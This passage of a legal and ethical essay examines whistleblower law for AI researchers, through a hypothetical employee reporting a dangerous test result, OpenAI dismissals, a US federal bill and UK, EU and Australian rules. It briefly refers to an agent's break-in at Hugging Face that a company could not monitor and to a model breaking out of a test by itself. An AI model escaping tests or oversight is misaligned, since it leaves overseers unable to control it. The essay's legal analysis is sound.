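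None of the three is known to have filed a claim, but they may have done so privately, since a complaint to a government agency can stay out of the news and arbitration is private. If they haven't, they still have time to file under the contractor laws and most of the other laws that might apply.

### If they had been talking to a committee

The researchers' main legal problem is that OpenAI objected to their contacts with outside safety researchers, who are not on any of the relevant lists of protected recipients. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI, says California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report within their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan, who quotes him, agrees that the three probably don't qualify for protection. Bullock also thinks the law probably *shouldn't* protect disclosures to outside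 safety groups, though he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three researchers.

An employee can't get around this by arguing that the information would have reached Congress eventually. Boeing fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, for breaking its policy on contacts with the media after they talked to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley covered them because a newspaper report might lead Congress or the authorities to act. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument and held that the Act protects only disclosures to the recipients it lists.

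Suppose instead that the three had sent the same messages to the staff of a congressional committee. The staff would have been permitted recipients under the contractor laws, and the company's explanation would have helped the three prove causation. They would still have needed to show that OpenAI held a suitable federal contract and that they were reporting a substantial and specific danger. The Hugging Face break-in would have helped them show the danger, because they could have cited it as harm that had already happened when warning that OpenAI could not properly monitor such agents. Disclosing details of a model's architecture would be harder to defend, unless the staff needed them to understand the danger.

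Using disappearing messages would have been a mistake in that case too. An employee who claims protection has to prove what she told the committee, and she loses her best evidence when the messages are deleted.

The case would have been harder if the researchers had talked to both Greenblatt and the committee. OpenAI could then have said that it fired them for talking to Greenblatt, not for talking to the committee. Under the contributing factor test, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired them for the chats with Greenblatt alone, but under the "but for" test, the researchers would have had to prove that it would not have. Someone in Dana's position who wants advice before writing to Congress should therefore ask a lawyer, not a friend at a safety organisation.

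As things stand, the three may have a better claim based on what they told OpenAI itself. According to Free Press Journal's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, they campaigned inside the company to keep AI systems open to outside scrutiny. California law protects internal reports, so they could argue that OpenAI fired them for those reports and used their outside contacts as an excuse. But general advocacy of openness isn't enough. They would need to identify a specific occasion when they reported a violation of law, or a catastrophic danger under SB 53, to someone with authority over them or the power to deal with it.

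### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the safety executive

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, after checking it for anything sensitive. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he said he had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of just giving him a warning. The following month, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

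*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, lists some of the company's other complaints as Aschenbrenner reported them, including that he talked to a think tank and messaged a friend about his view that advanced AI would probably become a government project. He said that conversations like these were normal at OpenAI. That would be useful evidence in court, because a court might ask why the company enforced a loose rule against only him. But the memo would have helped him legally only if it reported something that a whistleblower law covered. Poor security at a private company is not necessarily illegal, and SB 53 did not yet exist.

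KFGO reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026 after she opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague rather than a breach of confidentiality. She called the allegation "absolutely false". If she sued for retaliation, the two sides would argue over whether the discrimination happened and whether OpenAI really believed it had. She might lose even if she disproved the company's explanation, because opposing a lawful product is an ethics concern, and OpenAI could lawfully have fired her for it unless she had also reported a violation or some other protected subject.

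## The proposed federal law for AI whistleblowers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bill that would let Dana warn a Senate committee about a danger without having to identify a broken law. It would apply in every state, whether or not her employer had listed shares or federal contracts. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Democrat, and two more senators from each party. It has not become law, and its wording leaves several of Dana's problems unsolved.

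### Security lapses and violations of federal law

An employee could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that matches or exceeds the state of the art. She would not have to show that the lapse endangered anyone or broke a law. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies and William Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's access controls would both fit this definition well. A report that a model broke out of a test by itself would fit poorly, because the definition requires that a person could acquire the technology.

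She could also report an "AI violation", which includes any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. This goes well beyond AI developers, since it would presumably cover a bank that broke a federal lending law while using an AI system. But it leaves out state law, and states have written most of the rules on AI safety. If Dana's employer left her test result out of a report that California's SB 53 requires, that omission alone would not violate federal law.

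In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend adding state AI laws to the definition. They wrote their critique for two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, and want Congress to pass the bill with amendments. Three of the four also co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two pieces are not independent.

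### A danger, and a failure to respond to it

The other kind of AI violation, which matters more to Dana, is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. She would therefore need to believe both that the danger exists and that someone has failed to deal with it properly.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the bill's words about failing to respond. They say the wording is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and expect courts to take years to settle its meaning. They also warn that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The wording would give employers something to argue about, but the critics overstate the problem when they write that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. The bill also protects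 reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so she could win even if a judge later decided that the company had done enough.

The phrase also has a sensible purpose. Safety teams test models to find dangerous behaviour, and a company that finds some and promptly starts fixing it has done what most people would want. Without the phrase, an employee could take every such finding to Congress with full protection. New York handles the same problem more clearly by asking the employee to tell a supervisor first, so she knows what she has to do.

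If Dana sent her summary the morning after the test, she would struggle to show that her employer had already failed to respond. She would have a much better case if her manager had told the team to drop the subject, or if the company had set a release date without changing the model. Her summary should describe the company's reaction as well as the test.

### Whom the bill covers, and whom they may tell

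The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike SB 53, it does not require safety to be part of their job.

The bill mostly leaves out outside testers. Developers let organisations such as METR examine their models before release, often without paying them. The bill would bar METR from punishing a researcher it employs for talking to Congress. But it would not clearly stop the developer, which doesn't employ her, from cutting off her access or pressing METR to take her off the work. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement with its developer, and let them go straight to court.

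Congress closed a similar gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2010, when it added subsidiaries of listed companies to the Act. According to Gitau and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy had objected that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company.

Under the bill, an employee may report to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies or "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". She may also tell her supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The bill uses the same words for Congress as Sarbanes-Oxley, so Dana's email to committee staff would probably count as a report to Congress. If the committee had already opened an investigation, she could also rely on a separate clause that protects people who assist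 "any investigation of Congress".

State legislatures and city councils are not on the list, so the bill would not protect testimony before the New York City Council. Journalists and outside safety researchers are not on it either, so OpenAI's three dismissed researchers could not have used the bill to defend their contacts with METR or Ryan Greenblatt.

### "Lawful act" and the confidentiality agreement

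The bill protects an employee only for a "lawful act", a phrase that also appears in Sarbanes-Oxley and that the bill does not define. Dana's employer might argue that she acted unlawfully because she broke her contract. This argument should fail because no contract or company policy can waive or alter the rights the bill creates, and a confidentiality agreement would do so if it made every disclosure an unlawful act.

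Trade secrets are a harder problem. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover Dana, because she is reporting a danger, not a violation of law. The new bill would call her employer's failure to respond an "AI violation" but would not make it illegal. If her summary contained a trade secret, the company could argue that she disclosed it illegally and so lost her protection. A judge might well reject that argument, because otherwise employees could safely report very little about a dangerous model. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence. The company could make a similar argument if she copied files without permission.

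The bill also gives Dana no express immunity from a lawsuit. Gitau and colleagues think the ban on waivers would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. They may be right. A court could also treat a lawsuit against her as harassment, which the bill forbids in the "terms and conditions of employment or post-employment". But a company would argue that these words cover jobs, references and shares, not its claim for breach of contract.

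Even on the critics' reading, the ban on waivers helps only employees who have already spoken, not those whose agreements have kept them silent. This omission is odd because *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) cites the chilling effect of such agreements on disclosures to the government, "including Congress", as a reason for the bill.

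Gitau and colleagues would copy SEC Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from impeding reports to the SEC. Under their amendment, an employer could not impose, keep or threaten to enforce an agreement that someone might reasonably read as forbidding a protected disclosure. Dana would probably gain more from this than from their other proposals. Her employer would have to rewrite the document she signed in her first week, and before she had to decide whether to write to the Senate, she would learn that she was allowed to.

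### The complaint and its deadlines

If the company fired Dana, she would follow the same route as under Sarbanes-Oxley. She would file a complaint with the Labor Department, and if 180 days passed without a final decision, she could sue in federal court unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. Her employer could not send the case to arbitration or mediation first.

The bill borrows the department's procedure, including the contributing factor test, from an aviation safety law. But it expressly applies that test only to complaints to the department, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies it to lawsuits as well. An employer could therefore argue that an employee who goes to court must meet the harder "but for" test. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, but correcting the text would be safer than relying on a judge to infer what they meant.

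The bill would let an employee sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after she learned the relevant facts, with a limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as allowing whichever of the first two dates is later. But she can sue only if she has complained to the Labor Department. The aviation law gives her just 90 days to do that, and the bill sets no longer period. An employee who calls a lawyer four months after her dismissal, believing she has six years, might already have lost her claim.

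### Double back pay, and shares

If Dana won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. The department or the court could also order "any other appropriate remedy". None of these provisions mentions shares.

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures of about $557,000 a year for median pay among Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who earned that much, half of it in equity, and was out of work for two years would lose about $557,000 in salary and the same amount in equity. If back pay means salary only, doubling it would give her $1.1 million, which only covers the salary and equity she lost. If back pay includes equity, she would get $2.2 million.

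Courts have not settled which calculation is right. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets an employee recover lost vested shares, and probably unvested ones too, but they warn that judges often consider the value of such awards speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages. Shares in a private company are especially hard to value because they have no market price. The critics would define back pay to include equity, and Sayidali and colleagues would also list clawing back equity as a form of retaliation. The second change would matter more to someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, whose company had threatened to take back shares he already owned.

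If a company dismisses a researcher on a work visa and stops sponsoring her, she may have to leave the country long before the Labor Department decides her case. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing sponsorship after a protected disclosure as retaliation, and would let her stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her case continued. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation.

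### What employers could object to

Whistleblower protection has been less controversial than most AI regulation. LawAI reports that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, approved of its successor, SB 53. A company could still make serious arguments against the federal bill.

Opponents of the bill could complain that its terms are vague. The definition of AI includes systems "designed to act rationally", and almost any business that pays someone for work counts as an employer. A warehouse worker could present an ordinary dispute over unpaid overtime as an AI violation if software had calculated her hours. Supporters could reply that courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that the bill excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors. But nobody has interpreted "appropriately respond".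 Employers and whistleblowers both have reason to want Congress to define that phrase, though they would want different definitions.

Leaks are a more serious worry. Unlike the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the bill does not require an employee to make her disclosure in confidence. It also doesn't limit how much she may send or require her to leave out hazardous details. But it doesn't protect employees who go to the press, and the word "lawful" should exclude people who steal files or reveal classified information. An employee with a safe way to reach Congress also has less reason to talk to a journalist. Still, Congress could reasonably require her to send no more than she needs to explain the danger, as some judges already do in cases about copied documents.

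The critics' proposals would add to this worry. They would protect disclosures to the public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. This protection would not cover classified information, but a private company's test results are not normally classified, even if they show how to make a weapon.

Employers might also fear that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could email a senator to protect her job. Her motives would not matter under the bill, and the aviation law's penalty for a frivolous complaint is at most $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees. But she would need a reasonable belief in what she reported, and lying to a congressional investigation is a crime. A company with records of her poor work from before the email could use them to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

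That would become harder if Congress accepted another of the critics' proposals, a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a disclosure is retaliation. The employer could rebut the presumption, and California already has a similar rule. But a dismissal soon after a disclosure is already useful evidence under the contributing factor test, so the presumption would help Dana fairly little and give employers a better argument against the bill.

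### The bill in committee, and the Great American AI Act

The Senate referred Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows the bill still in committee and lists no hearings. MeriTalk named Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, as leaders of the House version. In June 2025 the National Whistleblower Center and 21 other organisations signed a letter supporting the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Most of them campaign on technology, consumer rights or whistleblowing.

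A year later, Obernolte included whistleblower protection in a much larger proposal, the draft Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, he had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the draft as making the leading state laws against retaliation a national standard.

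That could mean less protection than Grassley's bill offers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk as SB 53, and its definition of a frontier developer excludes companies with annual revenue of $50 million or less. A whistleblower rule built on these definitions would not cover a researcher at a small start-up, or one whose model endangered 20 people, because the threshold is more than 50. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the current proposals.

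ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or in the House, because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. The draft's suspension of state AI laws is far more controversial than its whistleblower section, which is unlikely to be the reason if it fails.

### The amendment to the defence bill

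On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to speed up their proposal by filing it as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach proposals that might never get a vote of their own. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to the original 2025 bill. They list protection for contractors among the amendment's improvements, although the original bill already covers independent contractors.

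The Congressional Record (2026) lists the proposal as amendment 6115, one of more than 200 that senators filed that day, and records that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". In the Senate, this means the amendment was available for a vote, not that senators had adopted or rejected it.

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had agreed, which it described as the product of the House bill and the bill the committee had reported on 16 June. The committee reported its bill eight days before Grassley and Coons filed their amendment, and its December announcement does not mention a vote by the full Senate. Unless the House had passed something similar, the amendment could have survived only if the negotiators added it. They were willing to add unrelated material, since the agreed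 text also covers forests and water projects.

It is unclear whether the AI whistleblower amendment was added to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The titles on procurement and research contain no section on AI whistleblowers, but a rule about private employment would more naturally go in a later title or in the division headed "Other Matters". Dana should not rely on the amendment unless her lawyer can find it in the law that the president signs.

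Her lawyer should also read any such section carefully, because a different proposal uses similar language. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House plan for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department that provides for "protected disclosures". A rule about the department's own incidents would not necessarily protect a private developer's employee who writes to the Senate.

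Grassley's original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. If Congress eventually passes it, Dana probably could not bring a claim under it if her employer fired her even one day before it took effect, because courts normally presume that a new law does not apply to past conduct.

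## The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

British law lets a private-sector employee warn a member of Parliament about a danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Australian law does too, but only after the employee has told a regulator and, except in an emergency, waited 90 days. Since August 2026, EU law has covered reports that a company is breaking the AI Act, though it directs people to regulators and treats a warning to a politician much like a leak to the press. An employee generally has to work in a jurisdiction to use its employment protections, so none of these laws would stop Dana's employer from firing her in San Francisco.

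### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added whistleblower rules to Britain's main employment statute, the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. The rules cover workers in every industry. To qualify, a worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show one of several listed problems, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. Unlike California's SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of casualties. The danger can be in another country, so a researcher in London could report a model that her company was training in Texas.

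Since 2013 she must also reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. Government guidance from April 2026, *Whistleblowing*, says a tribunal may consider how many people the problem affects, how serious it is, whether it was deliberate and who is responsible. A warning about a dangerous model from a large developer should meet this test easily.

The Act lets workers report to their employer, their lawyer or a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list. Members of the House of Commons have been on that list since 2014, although they have no regulatory powers. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) (Amendment) Regulations 2022 Debate* (2022) that MPs are on the list to support constituents and help them reach the right regulator.

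An MP may receive a report on any matter that the list assigns to another person or body. Dana would therefore need to find a regulator whose entry covers a dangerous AI model. The Health and Safety Executive may qualify, since its entry includes risks to the public from other people's work. That argument seems untested, but she needs only a reasonable belief that the entry covers her concern. She must also reasonably believe that what she tells the MP is substantially true.

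Parliamentary staff and members of the House of Lords are not on the list. If Dana emailed a committee's staff, as she did in Washington, she could argue that they received the message on behalf of the MPs, but writing to the committee's chair would be safer.

If that argument failed, another rule might protect her. A worker may disclose information to anyone, even a newspaper, if she reasonably believes it is substantially true, does not act for personal gain and behaves reasonably in the circumstances. She must normally have told her employer or a prescribed person first, unless she reasonably expects to be punished for doing so or the problem is exceptionally serious. Tribunals consider who received the information, and telling a committee clerk is much easier to justify than telling a journalist.

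The Act also voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer, including an exit agreement, that would stop her from making a protected disclosure. The US immunity for trade secrets, by contrast, does not affect the employer's claim for breach of contract.

British judges also impose a duty of confidence on people who have not signed a confidentiality agreement, but they allow a public interest defence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former technicians had given the press the manufacturer's internal documents, which cast doubt on a breath-testing machine the police used on drivers. The Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish the documents without requiring proof that the manufacturer had done anything wrong.

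### Evidence to a select committee

Parliamentary privilege gives a witness stronger protection against a lawsuit. The Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. According to House of Commons (2022) guidance, nobody can therefore base civil or criminal proceedings on formal evidence given to a select committee. An employer could not sue over such evidence even if it contained a trade secret.

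Dana would have been safer in Washington with a subpoena, but a British witness does not need one for protection, because parliamentary privilege also covers evidence she volunteers. Anyone may send a written submission to a committee's inquiry. Committees can order people to appear but rarely do, and they have no statutory power to compel evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* calls that power a defining feature of public inquiries.

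However, a committee can refuse to accept a submission as evidence. According to the guidance, committees often turn away material that would be unlawful to publish without privilege, and Dana's summary might well fit that description. A committee can also accept a submission without publishing it, as committees usually do with commercially confidential information. Dana could ask for this, but the committee would decide. If she published the submission before the committee did, privilege would not cover her version.

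Most contact with Parliament is less formal, and privilege does not protect it. The House of Commons' *Privilege, confidentiality and FOI for select committees* excludes letters and emails from privilege, and another House of Commons guide excludes MPs' correspondence with constituents. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of debates, the Speaker ruled that parliamentary privilege could not apply to a lawsuit between people who were not members, after someone threatened to sue over a constituent's letter to an MP.

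The writer of such a letter may have a defence called qualified privilege if she had a duty or interest in sending it and the MP had a corresponding one in receiving it. But as Fowles (2026) explains in *A Practical Guide to United Kingdom Parliamentary Privilege in Judicial Review Proceedings*, that defence applies to claims for defamation, not for breach of confidence.

Parliamentary privilege can also hinder a whistleblower. The Foreign Office dismissed Josie Stewart, a senior official, for giving an anonymous BBC interview about Britain's withdrawal from Afghanistan. She told the Employment Tribunal (2023) that she had wanted to corroborate a colleague's evidence to a select committee, which former foreign secretary Dominic Raab had denied. The charity Protect reports in *Parliamentary Privilege creates a barrier to civil service whistleblowers* that she could not rely on parts of her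 own evidence because courts may not challenge what people say in Parliament.

Stewart won her case in 2025 anyway. But a tribunal might find it hard to examine whether Dana reasonably believed what she told a committee, so she should also report the danger in writing to her employer or an MP.

### The 1892 Act

Parliamentary privilege does not stop an employer from dismissing a witness. In 1891 the Cambrian Railway Company dismissed an employee, John Hood, mainly because of evidence he had given to a select committee on railway workers' hours. In its report, printed in Hansard, the committee rejected similar allegations about three other witnesses but found that the directors had censured Hood in a way likely to deter other railwaymen from testifying.

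One of those directors was an MP. When the House debated the case in April 1892, one member argued, according to Hansard, that dismissing a witness was a form of "molestation" and therefore breached Parliament's privileges. The Speaker reprimanded the directors, but the reprimand did not restore Hood's wages.

The *Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892* followed within months. Hansard records that in the debate on the bill, the MP Charles Darling pointed out that courts could already protect their witnesses and saw no reason to treat witnesses to inquiries differently. The Act makes it a crime to threaten, punish or injure someone for giving evidence to a committee of either House of Parliament, unless the witness gave it in bad faith. The court can order a convicted employer to compensate the witness for a lost job or wages.

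The Act is a fairly weak deterrent to an AI company, since its text sets a maximum penalty of £100 or three months in prison. Dana would get compensation under it only after a conviction, which would require proof beyond reasonable doubt of why her employer fired her. It also protects only people who have given evidence to an inquiry. A private tip to an MP does not count, and a submission the committee refused probably doesn't either.

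### Sophie Zhang's evidence on Facebook

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who had worked at Facebook for almost three years, gave evidence by video to a British parliamentary committee on 18 October 2021. Facebook had dismissed her the year before, citing her performance, according to *Another Facebook whistleblower says she is willing to testify before Congress* (O'Sullivan, 2021). The committee was examining a draft law on online safety, which Zhang had read in full.

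Her job was to fight spam, but in her spare time she looked for networks of fake accounts that governments used to influence politics. In the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), she described one that supported the president of Honduras. She had briefed a Facebook vice president about it. The company took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the network, which returned immediately. Around the end of 2019, managers told her to stop this work or lose her job.

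Confidentiality agreements normally cover this kind of internal detail, and it was useful to the committee. Zhang warned that the bill relied on companies to assess themselves, which could encourage them not to look for problems. She suggested that Ofcom, the communications regulator, post banned material on each platform in a controlled test and measure how much the company caught.

Privilege would have stopped Facebook from suing her in England over this evidence. It would not have covered her interviews with journalists or the long memo she wrote when she left, which *BuzzFeed News* had reported a year earlier. A court in California, where she lived, does not have to apply Britain's parliamentary privilege. The 1892 Act could give her little protection because she had already lost her job.

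Her own choices probably protected her more. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *A Facebook Whistleblower*, she turned down a $64,000 severance package to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement. Facebook is not known to have sued her. Dana could offer evidence to a British committee from San Francisco in the same way, but her company could dismiss her for it under American law if she still worked there.

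### The three channels of the EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and data protection. It does not require them to protect someone who reports a danger that breaches no EU rule, although they may choose to offer broader protection.

An employee can report inside her company, which must provide a channel for this if it has at least 50 workers. She can also report to an external authority her country has designated. The Directive encourages her to try the company first if it can deal with the breach and she does not fear retaliation, but does not require this.

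Going public is normally the last resort. The Directive protects her for doing so if the external authority has failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if an external report would put her at risk of retaliation or probably achieve nothing.

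A parliament is not ordinarily an external channel, because governments designate bodies that can investigate a breach and tell the employee what they did. The Directive's preamble includes elected officials, along with journalists and campaign groups, in its examples of public disclosure. An employee who emails a member of parliament may therefore have to meet the conditions for going public, even if she asks for confidentiality.

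The Directive also protects reports to "relevant" EU institutions, but this may not cover her if she goes to the European Parliament instead. The preamble's examples, such as the European Commission and the EU's aviation safety agency, help to enforce rules, and a committee that writes laws does not fit well among them.

The Directive gives employees who disclose secrets much more protection than American law does. If an employee meets its conditions and reasonably believes that she must reveal a trade secret to expose the breach, the disclosure is lawful. Her employer cannot hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and no agreement can waive these rights. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime such as hacking. If the company then punishes her, the court must presume that it did so because of her report unless the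 company proves otherwise.

### Article 87 and the AI Office's reporting tool

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Before then, an employee had to show that her report also concerned another EU law the Directive covered, such as one on product safety.

This could turn Dana's ethics concern into a report of illegality. The AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health and safety. If her employer supplied such a model in the EU and ignored her test result, she could report a breach of that duty. Her case would be harder if the model were unreleased, but the Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur.

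An employee can send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before Article 87 of the EU AI Act protected the people who used it. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. It also lets the Office ask further questions without learning who sent a report, though the employer might still guess.

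### The balancing test in Halet v. Luxembourg

An employee whose report falls outside the Directive can still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Convention is separate from the EU and binds Britain as well as France. In 2012 Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist 16 confidential documents, most of them clients' tax returns. The documents showed how multinational companies arranged their taxes, largely within the law. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000.

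In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to five that Halet's conviction had violated his freedom of expression. It applied criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). A court must ask whether the employee had another effective channel, whether the information was authentic, whether the employee acted in good faith and how severe the punishment was. It must also weigh the public interest in the information against the harm the disclosure caused.

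The Court's account of the public interest helps people with ethics concerns because it extends beyond illegal acts to lawful but reprehensible conduct, and to matters that cause public controversy over whether they harm the public interest. A dangerous model could fall into either category. But the public interest is weaker the further the matter is from illegality, and the Court also counted against disclosure both the harm to PwC's clients and Halet's taking of the documents.

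In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), an intelligence officer who suspected illegal phone tapping told a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw his agency. The member advised him to hold a press conference, and a Romanian court later convicted him for what he disclosed there. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated his freedom of expression, partly because he had no effective official channel for reporting his concerns.

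The outcome of a balancing test is hard to predict. The Luxembourg courts had applied the same criteria to Halet and convicted him, and he waited more than ten years after his disclosure for the final judgment. Dana also could not sue a private company in the European Court. She would first have to ask a national court to protect her, then complain against the state if the court did not.

### Australia's two routes to a member of Parliament

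Australia's Corporations Act covers people who work for almost any company, including contractors and their staff. They may report misconduct or an "improper state of affairs", which includes conduct that "represents a danger to the public". Since July 2019 the Act has also protected some disclosures to journalists and to members of the federal, state and territory parliaments.

Dana could use the first route, a public interest disclosure, only if she had already reported the matter to a regulator such as the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). An internal report would not be enough. She would then have to wait at least 90 days and have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone was acting on her report. She would also have to reasonably believe that telling a member of Parliament was in the public interest, and notify the regulator in writing that she intended to do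 so.

The second route, an emergency disclosure, has no waiting period. It applies if she reasonably believes the information concerns a "substantial and imminent danger" to someone's health or safety or to the natural environment. She must still have gone to the regulator first, and must notify it again before going to the legislator. Under both routes, she may reveal only as much as the legislator needs to understand the problem.

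An employee who follows these steps is immune from civil and criminal liability for the disclosure. Her employer cannot enforce a contract against her because of it, and she can claim compensation if anyone punishes her for it. But she could lose this protection by choosing the wrong steps, for example by writing to a member of Parliament on the 80th day or by judging a danger to be imminent when it was only serious.

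Parliamentary privilege may still help her. Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 covers spoken evidence and documents submitted to a federal parliamentary committee, and makes it an offence to punish a witness. It is less clear when privilege protects someone who approaches a member privately. Rodrigues (2017), in *Parliamentary Privilege and Public Interest Disclosures*, gives the example of a nurse at Bundaberg Base Hospital in Queensland who took her concerns about a surgeon to a state legislator. He argues that legislation has dealt poorly with the issues the case raised.

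The Parliament of Australia's *Members of Parliament* traces Australian inquiries into whistleblowers, privilege and members of Parliament back to 1994. Privilege can make a claim harder to prove in Australia too, as it did for Josie Stewart. The Federal Court of Australia has considered whether a public servant could base a whistleblower claim on allegations in a privileged committee document.

### Dana in London, Paris and Sydney

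London would suit Dana best. She should ask the committee to accept a confidential submission before she sends any details, and write to its chair rather than its staff. If her employer fired her, she could ask a tribunal for an order to keep her salary coming until the hearing, but would have only seven days to apply. To win, she would need to show that the disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, which is harder than meeting the contributing factor test.

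In Paris, French law would let her report a "threat or harm to the general interest" without naming a broken rule. She could go straight to a designated authority or to the Defender of Rights, an independent official who helps whistleblowers. Parliament is not on the list of external recipients, so her email to its staff would probably be protected only if she had already tried an authority without success or if an exception applied, such as imminent danger. Her position would improve if a committee of inquiry summoned her, because a witness who refuses to testify can face two years in prison.

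In Sydney, the same email would probably not be protected under the Corporations Act because she had not gone to a regulator first. She would have to report to ASIC, which mainly regulates companies and financial markets and might well do nothing about an AI model. After 90 days, she could write to a senator. If the company planned to release the model next week, she would have to use the emergency route or make a submission to a parliamentary committee.

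## When is it right to break confidence and tell a legislator?

Dana could be right to send her summary from Sydney, where the law would probably let her employer punish her, and wrong to send it to an MP in London, where the law would probably protect her. Whistleblower laws decide who may be punished, and she also needs a moral justification for breaking a promise. The argument in her favour goes roughly like this:

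1. Dana promised to keep her employer's information confidential, which gives her a real reason to stay silent.
2. A serious danger to other people can outweigh that reason, even if the danger is legal.
3. She has good evidence that the model is dangerous.
4. The company knows about the danger and is not going to deal with it.
5. A Senate committee could help to reduce it.
6. She tells the committee no more than it needs to know.
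7. Therefore, she may break her promise and tell the committee.

The conclusion is only that she may tell the committee. Philosophers disagree more about whether she must.

### Reasons to keep the promise

Dana promised confidentiality in return for a salary. *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook chapter on professional ethics, calls confidentiality a *prima facie* duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. The chapter defends the duty mainly as a way to protect people who consult professionals. Patients tell doctors the truth only if they expect doctors to keep it private, and nobody should have to give up control of her private life to get medical help. An AI developer is not in a patient's position, and according to the chapter there is no strong reason to allow organisations as much secrecy as individuals. Dana also made her promise in her first week, when she had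 little idea what it would cover.

The company paid for the test and owns the result, which is a good reason not to sell it to a competitor. But ownership doesn't justify hiding a danger from the people it threatens. If a factory owner commissions a survey and learns that his well is poisoning the neighbours, he owns the survey but should still tell them.

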